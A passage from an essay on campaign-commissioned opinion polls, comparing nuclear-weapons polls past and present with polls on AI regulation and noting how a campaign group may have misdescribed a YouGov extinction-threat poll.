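Campaigners also commission nuclear polls. *Americans Across Party Lines Want the U.S. to Keep Nuclear Limits*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes a 2026 YouGov poll that the group paid for jointly with ReThink Media. In that poll, 91% of respondents wanted their government to negotiate an agreement with Russia that kept or lowered the limits on nuclear weapons.

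It is harder to say how common such polls were in the 1980s. Graham's compilation of 74 national polls on defence against nuclear attack, covering 1945 to 1985, left out private political polls, including the White House's, unless he had special permission to use them. Politicians with a stake in the answers were therefore commissioning polls then too, often without publishing them. But Gallup, Roper and news organisations produced the best-known figures on the likelihood of nuclear war, so campaigners had little influence on them.

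Sponsorship also seems to have less effect on AI polls than one might fear. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 56% of likely voters were more concerned than excited about AI, while Pew found that 52% of all adults felt this way in the same month. When the institute offered a choice between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, 78% chose the standards. YouGov had found in the spring that 75% wanted more regulation of AI, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center found in the summer that 68% thought the government had done too little. The questions differ, but all three organisations found large majorities in favour of more regulation.

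Campaigners can also misdescribe a poll they didn't pay for. *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction*, by the disarmament group London CND, reports that two-thirds of Britons in a YouGov poll of January 2025 saw nuclear war as the threat most likely to cause extinction. If YouGov used its usual question, people could choose up to three threats, so many of those who chose nuclear war may have thought another threat more likely.
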